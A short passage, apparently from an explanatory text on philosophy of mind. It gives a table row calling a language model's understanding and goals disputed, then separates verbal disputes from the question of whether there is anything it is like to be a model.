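| Language model | Disputed | Disputed: often correct, but it may not understand | Disputed | Disputed: it may have no goals of its own | Only because people replace poor models |

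Some of these disputes are mainly about words. People agree about how a thermostat works and disagree only about whether to call its states beliefs. Whether a language model is conscious is a different sort of question, because two people could agree about everything the model does and every step of its computation, and still not know whether there is anything it is like to be the model. If knowledge requires consciousness, they also would not know whether the model knows the colour of the card, however well it answered.
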